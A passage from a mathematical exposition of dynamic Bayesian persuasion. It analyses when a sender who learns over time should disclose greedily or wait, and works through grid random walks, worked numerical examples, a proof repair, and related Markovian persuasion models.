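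The gap is symmetric around l, so it removes the same amount of surplus as of deficit, and the two α² terms cancel. Solving for the cutoff,

x̂ = l − √{[(1 − l)² + l(1 − l)q(1 − 2α)]/(1 − q)}.

She therefore adopts a lower cutoff if q is higher, because she has more products that she knows to be good. If α is higher, she has used up some of the good products and the cutoff rises. Her payoff is

Γ(α) = α + w₂[(1 − q)(1 − α − x̂) + q(1/2 − lα)].

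The first term in the brackets is adoption when the signal had no content, and the second is adoption of products that the signal showed to be good.

These formulas hold only while x̂ is positive. If the second signal is good enough, the square root exceeds l and the formula gives a negative posterior. This happens when q[1 − 2α(1 − l)] is greater than (2l − 1)/l. The sender then recommends adoption in every case that might be good, and spends what is left of her surplus on products she knows to be bad. She passes over no good product, so the total probability of adoption is at its ceiling of 1/(2l), and

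Γ(α) = α + w₂[1/(2l) − α].

Arieli and colleagues do not treat this corner separately. Doing so gives a lower payoff than their formula but the same best α, because the payoff there rises with α under either calculation.

The premium for waiting takes a simple form in this example. A case that the sender holds back turns out to be bad with probability q(1 − l), which puts it x̂ below her marginal posterior. The premium is therefore

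q(1 − l) × x̂/(l − x̂).

The premium is zero when q = 0, because the sender learns nothing, and when x̂ = 0, because she has nothing better to replace a bad product with. A higher q raises the premium's first factor and lowers its last. Early adoption also raises x̂, so the premium grows with α, and the payoff is concave in α with a single best region.

### Early adoption as the signal improves

Arieli and colleagues use l = 3/4 and w₂ = 24/25 in their illustration. With these values, the greedy amount is 1/2, and a premium of 1/24 exactly offsets the loss from delay.

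The premium is highest at α = 1/2, so the sender should be greedy if the premium there is at most 1/24. At α = 1/2, l − x̂ = 1/(4√(1 − q)) and the premium is q[3√(1 − q) − 1]/4. This equals 1/24 at q = 0.089 and q = 0.840, so the greedy policy is optimal when q is below the first value or above the second.

The premium is lowest at α = 0, so the sender should stay silent at date 1 if the premium there is at least 1/24. At α = 0 the premium is q[3√((1 − q)/(1 + 3q)) − 1]/4, which equals 1/24 at q = 0.117 and q = 0.506, so silence is optimal for q between these values.

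In the remaining two ranges, she chooses the α that makes the premium equal to 1/24. The next table gives the solution for several values of q.

| q | Adoption at date 1 | Cutoff x̂ at date 2 | Adoption at date 2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | none | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.268 | 0.469 | 0.267 | 0.524 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.338 | 0.613 | 0.589 |
| 0.6 | 0.165 | 0.163 | 0.494 | 0.640 |
| 0.8 | 0.451 | 0.129 | 0.213 | 0.656 |
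| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.660 |

At q = 0.3, the sender does best to say nothing at date 1. When she then learns that a product she might have recommended is bad, she frees enough surplus to replace it with 1.8 products that have a posterior of 0.338. If she also waited at q = 0.6, she would know so many products to be good that her cutoff would fall to 0.089, and each failure would free enough surplus for only 1.13 replacements. She would learn about failures twice as often as at q = 0.3, but each discovery would be worth about a sixth as much.

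When q is at least 8/9, x̂ is zero whatever the sender does at date 1. Waiting then adds nothing to total adoption, so she should be greedy even if she is almost perfectly patient.

In the vaccination case, a government expecting a decisive trial next month therefore has less reason to hold back today's results than one expecting a trial with a one-in-three chance of being decisive. This assumes the government only wants people to be vaccinated. An adviser who cared about the receivers' payoffs would have strong reason to wait for the decisive trial.

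### How patient a sender must be to wait

Later evidence affects early adoption only if the sender is patient enough. With l = 3/4, the premium at the greedy policy peaks at 0.140, when q = 0.51, so a sender with w₂ below 1/1.140 = 0.877 is greedy whatever the quality of the second signal. At α = 0, the premium peaks at 0.062, when q = 0.3, so complete silence at date 1 is never optimal if w₂ is below 0.942. Arieli and colleagues' illustration passes through all three regimes because it uses w₂ = 24/25, which is above both limits.

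These limits depend on the receivers' threshold. Silence can be optimal only for w₂ above 0.985 if the threshold is 0.6, and only for w₂ above 0.917 if it is 0.9. A higher threshold makes surplus scarcer, so the sender runs out of it while she still has fairly promising cases. The surplus she saves by dropping a failure is then more valuable, because she can use it on those cases.

Urgun and Whitmeyer find a matching effect of impatience for a sender who persuades only by choosing when to stop. She stops earlier and persuades less often if she loses more from each further delay. In the two-signal sequence, total adoption likewise falls from 0.637 for a very patient sender to 0.532 for a greedy one.

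They prove that a higher signal-to-noise ratio makes the sender persuade at least as often, with no reversal. This is consistent with the reversals above because a higher ratio improves the evidence at every moment, including the present, whereas the two examples improve only later evidence. In their model, doubling the ratio is equivalent to running the same stream of evidence four times as fast, so she waits less for each piece of evidence and gathers more of it before stopping.

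They also measure how often the sender persuades, regardless of when. In both tables above, as in their model, total adoption rises steadily with the quality of the second signal. Only the split between the two dates shifts back and forth.

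## Learning in small steps: when an impatient sender reveals everything

When evidence arrives in many small pieces, the sender has to choose how much adoption to aim for at every date, and the best sequence of targets can be hard to find. Arieli and colleagues show that if the sender's posterior follows a random walk on a grid and she is impatient enough, she should be greedy at every date. She can then tell receivers nearly everything she knows until they adopt, without lowering her payoff.

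### How impatient is impatient enough

Number the grid points so that z₀ is the highest one below the threshold l. The points z₋₁, z₋₂ and so on lie below it, and z₁ is the lowest point at or above l. The sender starts at a single grid point below l and gets δ^(t−1) if adoption first occurs at date t. The number of dates may be finite or infinite. Writing Γ for the grid, Arieli and colleagues define

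δ(Γ) = the smallest value of (l − zⱼ)/(l − zⱼ₋₁) over all grid points zⱼ below l,

and prove that the greedy policy is optimal if δ is at most δ(Γ).

Each ratio is the fraction of the distance to the threshold that remains after the belief rises by one step. A case at zⱼ₋₁ falls short of the threshold by l − zⱼ₋₁, but by only l − zⱼ if the belief rises to zⱼ. A given surplus therefore covers more cases if the sender waits for the step. When the ratio is 1/2, the same surplus covers twice as many cases tomorrow as today, so a sender who values adoption tomorrow at half or less of adoption today gains nothing by waiting.

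Giving up one percentage point of adoption today can therefore bring at most 1/δ(Γ) points tomorrow, so the ratio limits the premium for waiting to 1/δ(Γ) − 1. In their 2024 version, Arieli and colleagues state the condition with the ratio's reciprocal, which is the largest factor by which one step down can lengthen the distance to the threshold.

On an evenly spaced grid that contains l, the lower points are one, two, three or more steps below l. The ratios are therefore 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and δ(Γ) = 1/2 however fine the grid is. If l instead lies ε′ above z₀ and the steps have size ε, the smallest ratio is ε′/(ε′ + ε), which is below 1/2. This ratio approaches zero as l approaches z₀ from above, because a case that reaches z₀ then needs almost no surplus.

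Suppose next that the sender repeats a trial of accuracy p and that l = 1/2. Then z₀ = 1 − p and z₋₁ = (1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²). The distances to the threshold are p − 1/2 and (p − 1/2)/(p² + (1 − p)²), so

δ(Γ) = p² + (1 − p)² = 2p² − 2p + 1,

which is the probability that two results agree. It is 0.625 for an accuracy of 3/4 and approaches 1 as the trial becomes perfectly accurate.

The bound is also close to 1 if the grid has a wide gap just below l. Suppose l = 0.70 and the belief moves in steps of 0.01 but cannot lie strictly between 0.50 and 0.70. From 0.50, the sender's belief usually falls to 0.49, and with probability 1/21 it jumps to the threshold. No step takes it much closer to the threshold without reaching it, so waiting does little to make persuasion easier in doubtful cases.

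| How the sender learns | Threshold | z₀ | z₋₁ | δ(Γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even steps of 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| Even steps of 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.286 |
| Repeated trial, accuracy 3/4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.625 |
| Repeated trial, accuracy 3/4 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.468 |
| Repeated trial, accuracy 9/10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.820 |
| Steps of 0.01, gap from 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.952 |

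The condition is hard to meet when learning is smooth. Suppose the belief moves by 0.05 once a week, and the sender values adoption next week at half of adoption now. On a grid that contains l, δ(Γ) is 0.5, so she just meets the condition. If she learned at the same rate in steps of 0.025, her belief would have to move four times a week, because the expected squared movement per step is a quarter as large. Her discount factor per step would then be 0.5^(1/4), or about 0.84, while δ(Γ) would still be 0.5, so she would no longer meet the condition. The theorem therefore applies mainly when evidence comes in sizeable pieces or the sender is very impatient.

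The condition is also conservative. With an accuracy of 3/4, a threshold of 0.72, a prior of 1/2 and only two dates, the premium for waiting is 0.068, and the greedy policy is optimal for any δ up to 0.936. The theorem guarantees this only up to 0.468. Its bound is lower because the proof must cover every mix of cases the sender might have accumulated by some date, including a few near-certain cases alongside many doubtful ones, where waiting is worth much more.

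### Silence and openness lead to the same adoption

A greedy sender, as defined so far, says nothing until she recommends adoption. On a grid that contains l, receivers adopt at the same dates as they would if she told them her posterior at every date.

The reason is that the belief moves only one grid point at a time. It cannot get from below l to above l without first landing on l, where the greedy sender recommends adoption. She therefore never has cases above l to pool with cases below it, and she recommends adoption only when her posterior first reaches l. If she announced her posterior at every date, receivers would likewise decline until it first reached l and then adopt.

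Suppose the sender's posterior moves by 0.05 at each date, the threshold is 0.70 and the prior is 0.60. At date 1 her posterior is 0.65 or 0.55, and she cannot persuade anyone. At date 2 it is 0.70 with probability 1/4, 0.60 with probability 1/2 and 0.50 with probability 1/4. If it is 0.70, the date-2 receiver adopts whether she has been silent or open. Otherwise he declines under either policy. If she has kept silent and does not recommend adoption, his belief is 0.567, the weighted average of 0.60 and 0.50. If she has been open, his belief is 0.60 or 0.50.

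The sender stops being open at adoption, because the next posterior will be 0.65 with probability one half, and anyone who learned this would decline. Arieli and colleagues therefore describe the policy as fully transparent only up to the moment of adoption. Receivers don't benefit from this openness, since they adopt at a belief of exactly l, as they would under a silent sender.

If l lies between two grid points, the belief can jump over it, and the sender has to be slightly less open. She announces her posterior truthfully until it reaches z₀. At the next date it will be z₁, above the threshold, or z₋₁. If it is z₁, she recommends adoption. If it is z₋₁, she sometimes recommends adoption anyway, just often enough that a receiver who hears the recommendation has a belief of l. Otherwise she announces z₋₁ and is fully open again until her posterior next reaches z₀.

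To find how often she succeeds from z₀, note that receivers know she is there and will next believe either l or z₋₁. These must average to z₀, so she secures adoption with probability

(z₀ − z₋₁)/(l − z₋₁).

With a trial of accuracy 3/4, a threshold of 0.72 and a prior of 1/2, the sender reports a favourable result with probability 0.25/0.47 = 25/47, the same as under the greedy policy. The trial gives an unfavourable result with probability 1/2, but she reports one with probability only 22/47.

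From z₀, the highest posterior below the threshold, the sender's next signal fails to bring adoption with probability (l − z₀)/(l − z₋₁). This is one of the ratios in the definition of δ(Γ), and it is the smallest one in every row of the table. In those cases, she is impatient enough if her discount factor is no greater than this probability.

The silent greedy sender and the nearly open sender may recommend adoption in different individual cases. At z₋₁, the silent greedy sender treats a belief that has just fallen from z₀ the same as one that has just risen from z₋₂, whereas the nearly open sender hides bad news only when the belief has just fallen. Their payoffs are still equal. The future steps of a random walk don't depend on how it reached its current position, so both senders remove the same mass from each posterior at each date, and the probability of adoption at every date is the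 same.

### The same total, at different speeds

Revealing everything also does not reduce the sender's total adoption. The public belief is a martingale that starts at the prior π. If the adoption threshold l is on the grid and the grid runs down to zero, then over an unlimited number of dates the belief either reaches l, where receivers adopt, or falls toward 0. If adoption occurs with probability P, the average of these outcomes is P × l + (1 − P) × 0, which must equal π. So P = π/l, which is the most total adoption any sender can achieve. With π = 0.60 and l = 0.70, P is 6/7, or about 0.857.

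The same calculation applies if l lies between grid points, provided the sender hides some bad news at the last step, since receivers then still adopt at a belief of exactly l. If she revealed everything, they would adopt at z₁, and the total would fall to π/z₁. In the example with accuracy 3/4, that is (1/2)/(3/4) = 0.667 instead of 0.694. The total is also lower if learning stops at some belief a above zero. Beliefs then end at either l or a, and the sender secures adoption with probability (π − a)/(l − a).

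The greedy policy reaches the ceiling, so another policy can improve on it only by speeding up adoption. The sender's payoff depends on how long her belief takes to reach l, and there is a simple approximation on an evenly spaced grid.

Let c be the expected payoff of a greedy sender whose posterior today is one step below l, counting adoption today as 1. Tomorrow, with probability 1/2, her posterior reaches l and she gets δ. Otherwise it is two steps below l, and she has to climb one step and then another. Each climb takes a random number of dates with the same distribution as the climb she faces today, and the two are independent. The expected discount over both is therefore c × c, so

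c = (δ/2)(1 + c²).

This quadratic equation has two solutions, whose product is 1. Since c is below 1, it is the smaller one:

c = (1 − √(1 − δ²))/δ.

By the same argument, her payoff from k steps below l is c^k. UC Davis' *First Passage of a One-Dimensional Random Walker* contains this derivation for a gambler who bets a dollar at a time until he is first a dollar ahead, whatever his probability of winning each bet. In a fair game he eventually gets there with probability 1, but the average number of bets is infinite. The probability that he gets there is 0.5 within one bet, 0.77 within 11 and 0.92 within 101.

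The value of c is 0.268 for δ = 0.5 and 0.627 for δ = 0.9. These payoffs are for a sender who already has today's posterior. A sender whose prior is k steps below l has not yet seen her first signal, and her payoff is c^k/δ because adoption at date 1 counts as 1. With a prior of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.70, she starts two steps away, and her payoff is 0.144 for δ = 0.5 and 0.437 for δ = 0.9. The probability that she ever secures adoption is 0.857 for both values of δ.

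The formula c^k is only approximate because the grid ends at 0, where the sender knows that the product is bad and her belief stops moving. Arieli and colleagues justify it by imagining two senders, one a step ahead of the other, whose beliefs always move up or down together. The beliefs reach their next grid points at the same time unless the lower one hits 0 when the other one would have recovered. That requires a trip almost to the bottom and all the way back, which has a probability of order ε² when the steps have size ε. The exact payoff is also easy to write down. If l is K steps above 0, it is

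(c^k − c^(2K−k))/(1 − c^(2K)).

With K = 14, k = 2 and δ = 0.9, this differs from c² by less than one part in 50,000.

The formula gives the greedy sender's payoff for any discount factor, but on this grid the theorem shows that the greedy policy is optimal only when δ is at most 0.5, and whether it is also optimal for an uninformed sender with δ = 0.9 is an open question.

### Why an impatient sender should not wait

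Arieli and colleagues prove the theorem first for a finite number of dates, working backward. Being greedy is obviously best at the last date. They then assume it is best from tomorrow onward, whatever mass the sender has left, and need only show that she can't gain by holding something back today and being greedy afterward. Because random walks preserve the Blackwell order, they only have to check the case where she holds back by using a smaller interval around l.

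A first comparison counts only today's and tomorrow's adoption, and assumes that the sender either persuades as many receivers as she can today or says nothing until tomorrow. Which option is better for her depends on how low today's greedy cutoff is.

If the cutoff is z₀, waiting does not raise total adoption. Every case she could use today is at z₀ or above, and if she waited, she would use all of them tomorrow. The cases above z₀ would still be at or above l. Those at z₀ would have moved to z₁ or z₋₁, and z₋₁ would then be the highest belief below l that she held. She might as well use them all today, whatever δ is.

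If the cutoff is below z₀, the sender has enough surplus that she is already using it on poor cases, and waiting can raise total adoption. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.05, the threshold is 0.70, and she holds a mass of 0.01 at a posterior of 1 and 0.99 at 0.60. The mass at 1 gives her a surplus of 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. Recommending adoption at 0.60 uses 0.10 of surplus per unit of mass, so today she can do this for a mass of 0.03, which brings total adoption to 0.04. Tomorrow half of the cases at 0.60 will have moved to 0.65, where adoption uses only 0.05 per unit. The same surplus then covers a mass of 0.06, for a total of 0.07.

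She prefers 0.04 today if δ is below 0.04/0.07 = 0.571, which holds whenever δ is at most δ(Γ) = 0.5. In general, waiting leaves the surplus unchanged on average and shrinks the shortfall of any doubtful case to no less than δ(Γ) times its original size. Waiting can therefore multiply the number of doubtful cases she covers by at most 1/δ(Γ), and it doesn't increase the number of good cases. The proof uses her impatience only in this comparison.

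One step in the published argument needs repair. Arieli and colleagues claim that waiting cannot change total adoption if tomorrow's greedy cutoff is one grid point lower than today's. Suppose, in the example, that the sender holds mass 0.10 at belief 1 and 0.90 at 0.60. Today's cutoff is 0.60 and tomorrow's would be 0.55, but total adoption is 0.40 if she acts today and 0.60 if she waits. The claim leaves out the cases at 0.60 that she would not use today, half of which rise to 0.65. The inequality still holds, and the theorem is unaffected, because any extra case she uses tomorrow is at 0.65 or below and uses up at least 0.05 of surplus per unit of mass.

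The sender may also persuade partly today, using an interval smaller than the greedy one. Because a larger interval always contains a smaller one, the unused part of the greedy interval is exactly the greedy amount for her remaining mass. The comparison above applies to that mass, so she does better to use the unused part today as well. Over two dates, then, no interval policy does better than being greedy at both.

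Arieli and colleagues show that holding back today also leaves the sender worse placed after these two dates, so later gains can't make up for her worse result over them. Compared with a sender who is greedy at both dates, she starts tomorrow with extra cases whose average posterior is l. If she recommended adoption in all of them, along with the cases the other sender uses tomorrow, both would end up with the same remainder. But she is greedy tomorrow, so she takes more of the highest posteriors and uses their surplus to add more low ones. For any x, this leaves her with no more mass at posteriors of x or above than the other sender has.

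The repeated trial with accuracy 3/4, a prior of 1/2 and a threshold of 0.72 illustrates this:

| | Greedy at dates 1 and 2 | Silent at date 1, greedy at date 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption at date 1 | 0.532 | 0 |
| Adoption at date 2 | 0 | 0.568 |
| Mass left at 1/2 | 0.176 | 0.119 |
| Mass left at 1/10 | 0.293 | 0.313 |
| Total mass left | 0.468 | 0.432 |

Waiting raises total adoption by 3.6 percentage points, but the adoption comes one date later. Waiting also leaves less mass at 1/2, from which the sender could soon persuade again.

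### Comparing what is left

Having more mass at or above every level is called *first-order dominance*. It clearly gives the sender an advantage today, but she must still have one after her next signal, and on an uneven grid first-order dominance can disappear by then.

On the earlier grid, with steps of 0.01 and a gap from 0.50 to 0.70, one sender has a posterior of 0.50 and another has 0.49. Tomorrow the sender at 0.49 will have a posterior of at least 0.50 with probability 1/2, while the sender at 0.50 will have one with probability only 1/21. The sender at 0.50 is therefore no longer ahead in the sense of first-order dominance. She still has an advantage, though, because if her posterior rises tomorrow it rises to 0.70, which the other sender cannot reach that day.

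The problem does not arise on an evenly spaced grid or with repeated trials of fixed accuracy. In both cases, a higher belief is always at least as likely as a lower one to step up, which is enough to preserve first-order dominance. But the theorem covers every grid, so the proof needs a weaker comparison than first-order dominance.

Arieli and colleagues say that one mass *dominates* another if the second can be turned into part of the first by raising some of its posteriors and then splitting posteriors into others with the same average. The dominating mass may have better cases, more informative cases or more cases. Unlike the Blackwell order, this order can compare masses of different sizes and averages. For masses of equal size, it is the *increasing convex order*, in which every increasing convex function has at least as high an average under the dominating mass. Urgun and Whitmeyer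 use the increasing convex order to compare random stopping times, where a sender with a convex cost of delay prefers the time that is lower in the order.

Dominance survives a step of the random walk because a belief cannot pass over a grid point. Suppose one sender is at x and another is at a higher point y. After a step, the lower sender is at a neighbour of x, which is at most y. Raising her belief to y and then splitting it between the two neighbours of y, as the walk would, gives the higher sender's distribution after her own step, so the higher sender still dominates. In the example, the sender who starts at 0.49 is at 0.48 or 0.50 tomorrow. Raising both beliefs to 0.50 and splitting 0.50 between 0.49 and 0.70 gives the distribution of the sender who starts at 0.50. If the two senders start at the same point and one has received additional information there, she keeps her advantage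 because the walk is Blackwell-preserving.

A sender with a dominating mass can always match the other sender's payoff by imitating her, as in the proof for interval policies. The cases the first sender uses have at least as high an average as the other's, so receivers obey, and the first sender still holds a dominating mass afterward.

This completes the argument for a finite number of dates. A sender who is greedy today and tomorrow gets at least as much from those two dates as one who holds back today, and she enters the third date with a mass that dominates the other's. Her best payoff from then on is therefore at least as high, and by assumption she gets it by staying greedy.

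The greedy policy is also optimal when there are infinitely many dates. Suppose some policy did better. As T grows, the payoffs of the best policy and the greedy policy over the first T dates rise to their infinite-horizon values. For a large enough T, the best policy would then also do better than the greedy policy over T dates, which contradicts the result for the finite case.

### A sender who starts with some evidence

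Working backward means checking every mass the sender might hold at any date, so the proof also covers a sender who has private evidence from the beginning. Arieli and colleagues show that the greedy policy is still optimal for δ up to δ(Γ) if her initial posterior is random, with an average below l, as long as all its possible values lie on alternate grid points. (If the grid has a highest or lowest point, it can belong to either set.)

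A sender who starts at one belief always meets this requirement, because she moves exactly one place at each date. A sender who has already seen any fixed number of results from a repeated trial also meets it. The proof uses the requirement when the greedy cutoff is z₀. If the sender also held mass at z₋₁, some of it could rise to z₀ tomorrow. She would prefer these cases to the ones that had fallen from z₀ to z₋₁, so she would no longer use tomorrow every case she could use today.

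The greedy policy need not reveal everything if the sender has private information before the first receivers arrive. Suppose a company starts from a prior of 1/2 and privately sees two results of accuracy 3/4 before date 1, when the first receivers arrive and a third result comes in. Receivers adopt if their belief is at least 0.72. The company's posterior at date 1 is 27/28, 3/4, 1/4 or 1/28. If it published its results, receivers would adopt at the two higher posteriors, which together have probability 0.5. Under the greedy policy, they also adopt in nearly half of the cases at 1/4, which raises the probability of adoption to 0.632. This works because the company can reach 27/28 in private, which is further above the threshold than a sender who started from a single belief would ever get before disclosing.

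The company's advantage lasts for one date. If it does not recommend adoption on that date, its posterior is 1/4 or lower and it has no surplus left. From that date on, it can announce its posterior at every date, hiding only occasional bad news after its belief has climbed back to 1/2, and still get adoption as often and as early as if it had stayed silent.

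## Why a patient sender may gain by waiting

On an evenly spaced grid that contains l, the greedy policy is optimal whenever δ is at most 1/2, even if the sender starts with some private evidence. Arieli and colleagues also prove that with no final date, small enough steps and δ above √2/2 (about 0.707), the greedy policy is not optimal for at least one starting distribution.

### A little certainty and many doubtful cases

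In their example, when the first receivers arrive, nearly all the probability mass is at a posterior two steps below l, and the rest is at 1. With steps of size ε, the mass at 1 is ε/(2 − 2l + ε). For l = 0.70 and ε = 0.05, the mass is 1/13 at 1 and 12/13 at 0.60.

The surplus from the certain cases is just enough to cover half of the doubtful mass when that mass is one step below l, or a quarter of it when it is two steps below. This holds for any ε, because smaller steps reduce the certain mass and the deficits together.

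A greedy sender spends the surplus today on a quarter of the doubtful cases. The other three-quarters stay two steps below l, where each is worth c² to her (c is the payoff from a case one step below l). When the steps are small, the certain mass is negligible and her payoff is about

1/4 + (3/4)c².

Suppose she instead says nothing at date 1. By date 2, half of the doubtful cases have risen to one step below l and half have fallen to three steps below. The surplus now covers all the cases that rose, and the others are worth c³ each. Her payoff is about

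δ(1 + c³)/2.

With δ = 0.9, c is 0.627, and the two payoffs are 0.545 and 0.561. On the coarser grid with steps of 0.05, they are 0.580 and 0.587, so silence still gives the higher payoff.

Silence doesn't raise total adoption in the long run, since both senders eventually reach the ceiling. It changes the dates. With very small steps, the probability that adoption has occurred is as follows:

| By date | Greedy from the start | Silent at date 1, then greedy |
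|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.531 | 0.563 |
| 7 | 0.590 | 0.609 |

The greedy sender does better only at date 1, which matters most to a very impatient sender. A more patient sender puts more weight on later dates.

### Why the good news is worth more a date later

If the sender waits for one more result, she learns which doubtful cases have improved enough that she can persuade the receiver in twice as many cases with the same surplus. If she uses the surplus today, half of it goes to cases that were about to get worse.

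A doubtful case that gets no help is worth c² under either plan, so the plans differ only in how much the surplus adds. Using the surplus today raises a case's value from c² to 1 and takes two steps of surplus, a gain of (1 − c²)/2 per step. Using it tomorrow raises a case's value from c to 1 and takes one step, a gain of δ(1 − c). With δ = 0.9, the gain per step is 0.304 today and 0.336 tomorrow.

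Waiting is therefore better if 2δ > 1 + c. Since c = (δ/2)(1 + c²), we can substitute δ = 2c/(1 + c²) and rewrite the condition as (1 − c)(c² + 2c − 1) > 0. This holds when c > √2 − 1, or equivalently when δ > √2/2.

The steps have to be small because the certain cases also adopt one date late. With steps of 0.05 and l = 0.70, the certain cases make up 1/13 of the total, and the sender gains from silence only if δ is above about 0.825. The advantage of silence also shrinks as δ approaches 1, because a very patient sender loses little when a case takes longer to reach l. At δ = 0.99, the payoffs for small steps are 0.815 and 0.818.

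### What the example leaves open

Arieli and colleagues leave two questions open. When the sender starts with private evidence, neither their theorem nor their example covers δ between 1/2 and 0.707 on this grid. When the sender starts uninformed, they do not know whether the greedy policy is ever suboptimal.

The example doesn't settle the question about an uninformed sender, because on this grid an uninformed greedy sender never holds cases above l. Working backward from later dates doesn't settle it either, because that requires the greedy policy to be optimal for every mass she might hold, and it isn't optimal for the mass in the example. Arieli and colleagues conclude that a proof would need another method.

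One such method works if there is no final date and l is on the grid. For x at or below l, let V(x) be the greedy payoff from a case whose posterior is x today. Then V(l) = 1, and V falls toward 0 as x decreases. Below l, V(x) is δ times the expected value of V after the next step, so each point on the graph lies below the straight line between its two neighbours, and the graph is convex. Extend the graph above l by continuing its last segment in a straight line.

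The discounted value of V never rises on average from one date to the next. Below l, it stays constant on average. From l upward, V is linear between the two neighbouring points, so its average doesn't change and its discounted average falls. V is also convex, so its average is at least its value at the average posterior. When an obedient sender recommends adoption at some date, the average posterior is at least l, so the average of V over those cases is at least 1.

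Each adoption thus uses at least one unit of V, discounted to its date, and the sender cannot use more than she starts with. An uninformed sender starts with an amount of V equal to the greedy payoff, so the greedy policy is optimal for her at every discount factor. The argument does not require even spacing, so it also covers repeated trials of fixed accuracy if l is one of the possible posteriors.

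The argument doesn't apply to a sender who starts with cases above l, because each step of surplus is worth 1 − c under V. She can earn 1 − c per step today only if she has cases one step below l, and in the example the nearest are two steps below.

For such a sender, the value of surplus depends on the date. If her greedy cutoff is k steps below l, a step of surplus is worth about (1 − cᵏ)/k today and at most (1 − cᵏ⁻¹)/(k − 1) tomorrow. The proportional rise is largest when k = 2. With a cutoff three steps below l, for example, staying silent for one date helps only if δ is above 0.765. When δ is at most √2/2 (about 0.707), the rise never makes up for the delay. Valuing surplus this way at each date, as in the check of the two-signal example, then gives an upper bound equal to the greedy payoff. So on an evenly spaced grid that contains l, with no final date, the greedy policy is optimal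 for δ up to √2/2 for every starting distribution that the theorem covers, and no uncovered range remains.

A final date changes both answers. If the example has only two dates, the cases that the greedy sender leaves two steps below l cannot reach l in time. She gets about 1/4, and a sender who waits gets δ/2, so waiting is better when δ is above 1/2. Since the theorem allows any number of dates, its bound of 1/2 cannot be raised on this grid.

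An uninformed sender can also gain by waiting when time is short. Suppose her prior is two steps below l and there are six dates. The probability of adoption is 29/64 under the greedy policy. It rises to 30/64 if she stays silent until date 6 and then pools everything, because some near misses that would otherwise fail lead to adoption when pooled with her few strong cases. With δ = 0.99, her payoff is 0.446 if she waits and 0.443 under the greedy policy.

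It is still not known how patient an uninformed sender must be to hold back when there is a final date, or how a sender, whether uninformed or with private evidence, should act when l lies between two grid points. For a sender with private evidence, the case of uneven grids is also open when the discount factor is above δ(Γ).

### Persuading someone about a changing state

Economists studied greedy disclosure earlier in a different problem, where the state changes and the sender sees it. In the model of Renault and colleagues, an advisor observes the state of a market at every date and an investor does not. The state follows a *Markov chain*, so the probabilities of tomorrow's states depend only on today's state. At each date the investor decides whether to invest, and the advisor earns a fee whenever the investor does.

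The advisor faces a similar tradeoff. If she reveals something about today's state, the investor also learns something about tomorrow's, which leaves her less to reveal later. Renault and colleagues define the greedy policy as the one that discloses the least information among those that maximise the probability of investment today. Under this policy, she says nothing if the investor is already willing to invest. Otherwise she builds her recommendation as a greedy learning sender does, using the investor's gain or loss in each state as the surplus or deficit. She can do this without knowing her discount factor or the chain's transition probabilities.

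With only two states, the greedy policy is provably optimal at every discount factor and from every starting belief. Suppose quality switches between high and low with probability 0.1 at each date, the investor's threshold is 0.72, and he starts at 1/2. The advisor first moves his belief to 0.72 with probability 25/36 and to 0 otherwise. By the next date, these beliefs have drifted to 0.676 and 0.1. She splits each of them between 0.72 and 0 again, and he invests with probability 0.939 from the first and 0.139 from the second. The overall probability that he invests at date 2 is 25/36 × 0.939 + 11/36 × 0.139 = 0.694, the same as at date 1.

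Whatever a sender who knows the state from the start discloses, the investor's average belief is 1/2 at every date, so the probability that he invests is at most 0.5/0.72. The greedy policy reaches this limit at every date, so her patience doesn't matter. A sender who learns over time often can't reach her limit at every date with a single policy, as in the two-signal example.

Ely's email problem also has two states, depending on whether an email is waiting. The principal wants a worker to keep working and not stop to check. One solution is a beep that sounds a fixed time d after an email arrives. A worker who has heard nothing knows that no email arrived more than d ago, so the probability she puts on one waiting never exceeds 1 − e^(−λd). If λ is one email an hour and she checks once the probability exceeds 1/2, a delay of about 42 minutes keeps her working until the beep. As with the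 greedy advisor, the principal reveals only enough to hold the belief at the threshold.

The restriction to two actions also matters. In *Markovian persuasion with two states*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues (2023) allow any finite number of actions and let the time between dates shrink to zero. They find that the sender should maximise her current payoff when the receiver's belief is below the chain's long-run average, and they treat beliefs above that average separately.

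### Three states can be enough for greed to fail

With more than two states, Renault and colleagues focus on *renewal chains*, in which the state stays the same until a random shock redraws it from a fixed distribution. If the investor's starting belief equals that distribution, the greedy policy is optimal for any number of states. From any other starting belief, some optimal policy becomes greedy after a random but finite number of dates.

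Before that point, the advisor may do better by staying silent. In the counterexample, the investor gains 1 in a good state, loses 1 in a severe state and loses 1/99 in a mild one. At each date, the state becomes mild with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays the same. The investor initially believes the state is good with probability 0.02 and severe with probability 0.98.

The greedy advisor pools the good cases with an equal probability of severe ones, so the investor invests with probability 0.04. Otherwise, the investor learns that the state is severe. It can then only stay severe or become mild, so he never invests. If the investor does invest at first, he can at most keep investing at every later date, so the advisor's total payoff at δ = 0.9 is at most 0.04/(1 − 0.9) = 0.40.

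If the sender says nothing at date 1, half of the cases become mild by date 2. The good cases then have probability 0.01, which is more than enough for the investor to invest when they are pooled with all the mild ones. The investor invests with probability 0.505, so date 2 alone is worth 0.9 × 0.505 = 0.455 to the sender.

Waiting helps for the same reason as in the example of Arieli and colleagues. Including doubtful cases takes much less good news tomorrow than today, and the good news keeps enough of its value in the meantime. But the amount needed falls far more here, so the advisor does not have to be patient. At δ = 0.5, the greedy payoff is at most 0.08 and a silent date is worth 0.25. On a fine grid, by contrast, one step down to the position that needs the least good news only halves the amount.

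Renault and colleagues also show that staying silent and then following the greedy policy is not always optimal. In the same example, an optimal advisor sometimes discloses information but mixes the states differently than the greedy policy does.

### Posteriors as states

As we saw, a learning sender fits this framework, with each of her posteriors as a state. The advisor's fee at each date also fits after scaling. If every receiver from date t onward adopts, and each adoption pays (1 − δ) times its discount factor, the total is δ^(t−1).

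The two-state theorem then covers only a sender who gets all her evidence at date 1 and learns nothing later, because a martingale that can take only two values cannot move. From the lower value, any chance of moving up would put its expected value above its current value. The two-signal example has six posteriors over its two dates, and a sender who keeps repeating a trial has infinitely many.

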